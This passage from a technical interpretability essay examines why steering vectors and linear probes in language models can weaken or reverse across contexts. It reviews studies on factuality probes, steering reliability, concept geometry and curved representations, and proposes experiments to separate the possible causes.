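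A changing G can therefore make a steering vector inefficient, but it can't reverse the effect of a small step. A reversal has to come from J(h)'β, the readout carried back to the earlier layer. Measuring only the metric could miss a reversal, because if J changed sign between two contexts, the pullback metric J'GJ would be the same in both, yet every vector would have the opposite effect.

### Factuality readings that reverse during a conversation

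Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) report the most striking reversals in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions, appended each possible answer in turn, and took the hidden state at the answer. They trained a logistic probe on these states to distinguish factual from non-factual answers to general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum.

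They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two examples of inverted answers. On new questions, the probe scored the false answers as more factual than the true ones. A probe for ethics reversed in the same way, and both results also appeared in Qwen3-14B. The researchers suspected that the probe had learned which answer the model was expected to give, so they trained a new factuality probe on questions asked both with and without the opposite-day prompt.

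Next they replayed two conversations that Gemma had not written. In one, a model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The new probe still read general facts roughly as before, but its readings reversed for questions about each conversation's topic. The model's own answers changed too:

| Questions about | Accuracy with no earlier text | After opposite-day prompt | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
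|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not given |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not given | not given | 0% |

The direction may therefore have worked correctly while the model's state changed, with the probe tracking which answers fit the role the model was playing. Lampinen and colleagues favour this explanation, and several of their results support it. When they replayed an argument between two models about consciousness, the readings swung back and forth with the speaker. Science fiction stories affected the readings much less than conversations did. Adding a turn in which the model criticised its earlier claims about chakras moved the readings part of the way back.

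The metric can't explain these reversals, because the probe's readings don't depend on it. The model also probably didn't change how it encodes factuality across all topics, since the same probe still worked on general facts after the same conversation. The model could have changed its encoding for one topic only, or the probe could have measured something other than factuality from the start.

The opposite-day experiment supports the second possibility for general facts. Once the training data included both settings, one direction separated true from false statements in both, so the original probe was a poor estimate of that direction. The same test would help with the chakra questions. If a probe trained on examples from before and after the conversation worked on new chakra questions in both settings, the earlier probe was again a poor estimate. If each setting needed its own probe, the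 model had re-encoded factuality. If no probe worked after the conversation, the model might no longer represent those facts in a form that a linear probe can detect.

One steering experiment produced a reversal that is harder to explain as a change of role. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction at the token before the answer that pushed the model towards "yes". With no earlier text, it worked as expected on the chakra questions, but after the chakras conversation it pushed towards "no". Half of the questions had "yes" as the true answer, and after that conversation the model got all of them wrong, so it was not simply answering "yes" to everything. Steering had much the same effect before and after the consciousness conversation.

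The readout J(h)'β therefore seems to have changed in one conversation but not the other, unless the steps were too large for the local formula. The steering direction came from a different position in the text than the factuality probe, so this experiment doesn't test whether that probe's direction influences the answers. The reversals in readings were weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and the readings changed little in the 4-billion-parameter version.

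### Steering that pushes some inputs the wrong way

Reversals also occur without a long conversation. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) steered Llama 2-7B-Chat at layer 13 on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. For each set, Braun computed the steering vector as the average difference between the hidden states after the two possible answers to 250 questions, then tested it on 500 other questions.

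Steering moved the log-odds of the two answers in the wrong direction on about a third of the test questions, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% between sets. Log-odds don't depend on the output metric G, so changes in G can't be the cause of these reversals.

Two geometric measures predicted which sets would be hard to steer: the average cosine between the individual differences and the steering vector, and the distance between the two groups of hidden states along that vector, relative to their spread. Sets with higher values had larger average effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way.

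The lengths of the vectors show how weak the agreement was. The steering vector is the average of the individual differences, so their components along it must average to its length. In the easiest sets, the individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector, which implies an average cosine of about 0.5, or an angle of 60 degrees. In the hardest sets they were more than four times as long, which implies an angle of more than 75 degrees. (These averages give longer differences more weight.)

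Braun concludes that a single direction is a poor approximation for many behaviours. This is plausible, but low agreement can have a simpler cause. Each difference includes the effect of the answer token itself, such as "Yes" instead of "No". If "Yes" shows the behaviour in some questions and "No" shows it in others, this effect changes sign between them and would lower the cosine even if one direction represented the behaviour perfectly.

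With 150 examples, most steering vectors had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector from 500 examples, so too little data is not the main problem. But a stable average can still be the wrong direction, so Braun also compared seven prompt formats, some with instructions or worked examples. Steering vectors for the same behaviour from different formats had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. No format was consistently best, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one were usually hard to steer with the others.

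This pattern suggests that better training prompts alone won't solve the problem. The results for individual questions are less clear, because success with one format was often only weakly related to success with another, and sometimes negatively. If the behaviour had no good direction for certain questions, those questions should fail with every format. Some failures therefore seem to depend on the particular vector as well as on the question.

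Two nearly perpendicular vectors can both raise the same log-odds if both have a positive dot product with J(h)'β. They may differ mainly in directions that have little effect on the answer, and the Euclidean angle between them doesn't show whether they do. The wide range of cosines therefore doesn't show that the model encodes each behaviour in seven ways.

Braun also used linear discriminant analysis and logistic regression to look for directions that separate the two groups better than the steering vector does. The groups had little or no overlap along these directions, even for behaviours that were hard to steer. This result provides almost no evidence about the encoding, because Braun tested the directions on the same 1,000 hidden states used to find them. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a linear boundary can almost always separate 1,000 points, however they are labelled.

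### Whether individual failures can be predicted

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation. It keeps the assumption that each concept has a fixed direction but drops the one that independent concepts can be orthogonal. A space with d dimensions can have at most d mutually orthogonal directions, so if a model has more than d concepts, some of their directions must overlap. This is true for any inner product, so changing the metric neither causes the overlap nor removes it.

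Each input's central axis is the difference between the model's normal hidden state and its state when the prompt also asks for the target concept. Under the hypothesis, this difference is a weighted sum of concept vectors, whose components perpendicular to the axis must cancel. A steering vector estimated from other inputs usually has a perpendicular component. According to the hypothesis, steering is easier if that component points towards the target concept and harder if it points towards competing concepts.

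When there are more than d concepts, many different combinations can add up to the same axis. Gao and colleagues therefore prove that the axis and the steering vector don't reliably determine whether the perpendicular component will help. They tested 100 concepts in Gemma-2B-IT and LLaMA2-7B-Chat, at two layers of each model, and used a language model to judge the outputs.

One test at layer 9 of Gemma compared pairs of inputs for the same concept. Inputs with similar axes were no more likely to need a similar steering strength before the concept appeared (correlation −0.034).

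Gao and colleagues also question whether separability predicts steering success. This can be reconciled with Braun's results because Braun compared average results between behaviours, while their test compared individual inputs within each concept. A measure can predict which behaviours are easy to steer without predicting which inputs will fail.

Their other evidence is weaker. When they shrank the part of the steering vector perpendicular to the axis, the concept and incoherent text both appeared only at higher strengths. But shrinking one part shortens the whole vector, which would be expected to have both effects. They also mapped a loss around individual inputs and found regions that helped the concept opposite regions that hindered it, but any smooth loss that slopes at a point will be lower on one side of it and higher on the other.

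The theorem rules out reliably predicting individual failures from the axis and the steering vector alone. Predictions can also use the hidden state and the text, which determine how a model responds. One backward pass through the later layers gives the local effect (J(h)'β)·v.

Picozzi's comparison of Fisher and Euclidean steps shows that such local measurements can predict well how efficiently a step steers. Across all 3,515 measurements, the median advantage of the Fisher step was 0.967 times the prediction made at the starting point. Because the comparison held the effect on the target equal, it tests how the metric affects efficiency but not whether a fixed vector keeps pushing the right way.

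### Why moving words need not move a concept

A change of context also changes the hidden states of individual words. Hu, Niu and Varma measured this in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026), using 23 base models from six families, with up to 32 billion parameters. They placed each of about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt and in five prompts that drew attention to the word's category, sensory properties, typical situations, emotional associations or general knowledge. A word's displacement is its hidden state in one of the five prompts minus its hidden state in the neutral prompt.

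The first principal component explained only 7.3–14.6% of the variance in displacements. Hu and colleagues conclude that no single direction dominates. However, they also report that the displacements typically pointed 38 to 50 degrees away from their average direction. Unrelated directions in such a large space would be close to 90 degrees apart.

The two results are compatible if the principal components were computed, as usual, after subtracting the average displacement. If all displacements had the same length, at least 25% of their total squared length would lie along the average direction, and at least 57% in the most uniform case. So a prompt seems to move words in a common direction and also add a shift specific to each word.

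Displacements vary systematically from word to word. At three depths in four models, concrete words moved in directions closer to the average than abstract words did, with correlations between −0.21 and −0.41. Words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less. Displacements in one model also predicted those of held-out words in other models better than chance.

None of this shows that concept directions change, because the displacements are of individual words. Suppose a prompt moves "king" by a and "queen" by b. The gender difference, queen − king, then changes by b − a. If a and b are equal, the difference stays the same, even if both words move in an unusual direction.

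Fixed concept directions could also produce different displacements for different words. For example, a prompt about sensory properties might add "yellow" and "sour" to "lemon" but "loud" to "drum". The study therefore provides no direct evidence about the metric or the encoding of concepts. Repeating the study with matched pairs of words and measuring how b − a varies would test the encoding.

### When one dimension is not enough

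Some concepts can't be represented by a single direction, even with better data and a better metric. For days of the week and months, Picozzi looked for a rotation that carries the model's predictions for each one to those for the next. The predictions traced nearly closed rotations, where a full circle means turning about 51 degrees per day or 30 degrees per month.

On a circle, the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday. The steps around any closed loop add up to zero, so averaging them can't give a steering vector for "the next day". Picozzi used the Fisher metric, so this isn't an artefact of Euclidean geometry. But the method assumes a rotation from the start and measures how well it fits.

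By contrast, for analogies such as country and capital, male and female words, verb tenses and comparatives, Picozzi found that the changes in probability shared a direction across examples. If probability changes point the same way, so do the changes in the average unembedding vector φ. This supports a fixed direction in the dual coordinates, but only for concepts of this kind.

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied a concept that varies continuously. They gave Llama 3.2 long series of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's prediction for the next one closely matched the distribution. With the standard deviation fixed at 100, the hidden states for different means formed a curve.

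They then steered last-layer states from a mean of 300 towards a mean of 700. Halfway along the straight line, the prediction had a mean of 500, but its spread was much too wide. When they instead followed the curve through the average states for intermediate means, the spread stayed much closer to 100.

The softmax formula shows that a straight line need not fail here. For a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, the log-probability of a number n is

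n·m/s² − n²/(2s²) + constant

If the standard deviation s is fixed, the logits depend linearly on the mean m, so averaging the logits for means of 300 and 700 gives exactly a normal distribution with mean 500 and the same standard deviation. The final normalization would sharpen this prediction rather than widen it, because the average of two hidden states is a shorter vector and normalization restores its length.

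The extra spread must therefore come from differences between the model's predictions and a true normal distribution. The tails are one likely source. When the mean is 300, the number 700 should be about 0.0003 times as likely as 300. If the model made it 0.01 times as likely, and made the same error for 300 when the mean is 700, then halfway along the line 300 and 700 would each be about three quarters as likely as 500, instead of about one seventh. Small errors in the probabilities of unlikely numbers can have this large an effect because a straight line in λ averages logits.

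The same formula implies that the standard deviation has no fixed direction even in a perfect model. Raising the standard deviation s changes the coefficients of n and n² in the ratio −2m to 1, so the direction depends on the mean m. Sarfati and colleagues also fitted one curve for the mean and another for the standard deviation. Adding the two curves did not reproduce the states for new combinations of mean and standard deviation, and the formula predicts this mismatch.

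They present probes as further evidence of curvature. Linear probes identified the mean with 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at the last, but a probe trained to distinguish 300 from 350 worked only for nearby means. The probe's threshold, which lies somewhere between 300 and 350, could also explain this failure. If that threshold stays fixed, 350 and 400 fall on the same side of it even when the mean lies along a straight line. Resetting the threshold for each pair would show whether the direction itself had changed.

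### Telling the causes apart

Each cause predicts a different experimental result:

| Cause | Result that would identify it |
|---|---|
| Changed metric | The vector's effect on log-odds stays the same, but off-target change varies; updating only the metric reduces that change |
| Re-encoded concept | Each context has a direction that works on new examples, but no shared direction works in both |
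| Poor estimate | A direction trained on both contexts works on new examples from both |
| Too few dimensions | No single direction works over the concept's full range, even in one context, but two or more together do |

Researchers also need to compare a probe's readings with the model's answers, since a reading may change because the model has changed its answer. They must also test on new examples, because in thousands of dimensions a shared direction can fit a small training set perfectly by chance.

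Picozzi's reusable updates and the *FishBack* experiment that replaced the pullback metric with the identity come closest to isolating the metric, because only the inner product differed in each. However, Picozzi reports the effect on new prompts as an average, which could hide prompts that moved the wrong way.

The opposite-day experiment by Lampinen and colleagues comes closest to distinguishing a re-encoded concept from a poor estimate of its direction, because they trained one probe on both contexts. The experiment doesn't address the metric.

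One experiment could measure both effects by adding the same vector v in many contexts and recording the local effect on the concept, (J(h)'β)·v, and the local disturbance, v'(J'GJ)v, in each. If the effect on the concept changed sign, the readout would have changed. If that effect stayed steady while the disturbance varied, the variation would come from the metric. Wang and Ponce's measure of how consistent a metric is between points could show how much the metric's shape varied across the same contexts. Braun's 36 sets of questions would be a good place to start, because the share of questions that move the wrong way is already known for each set.
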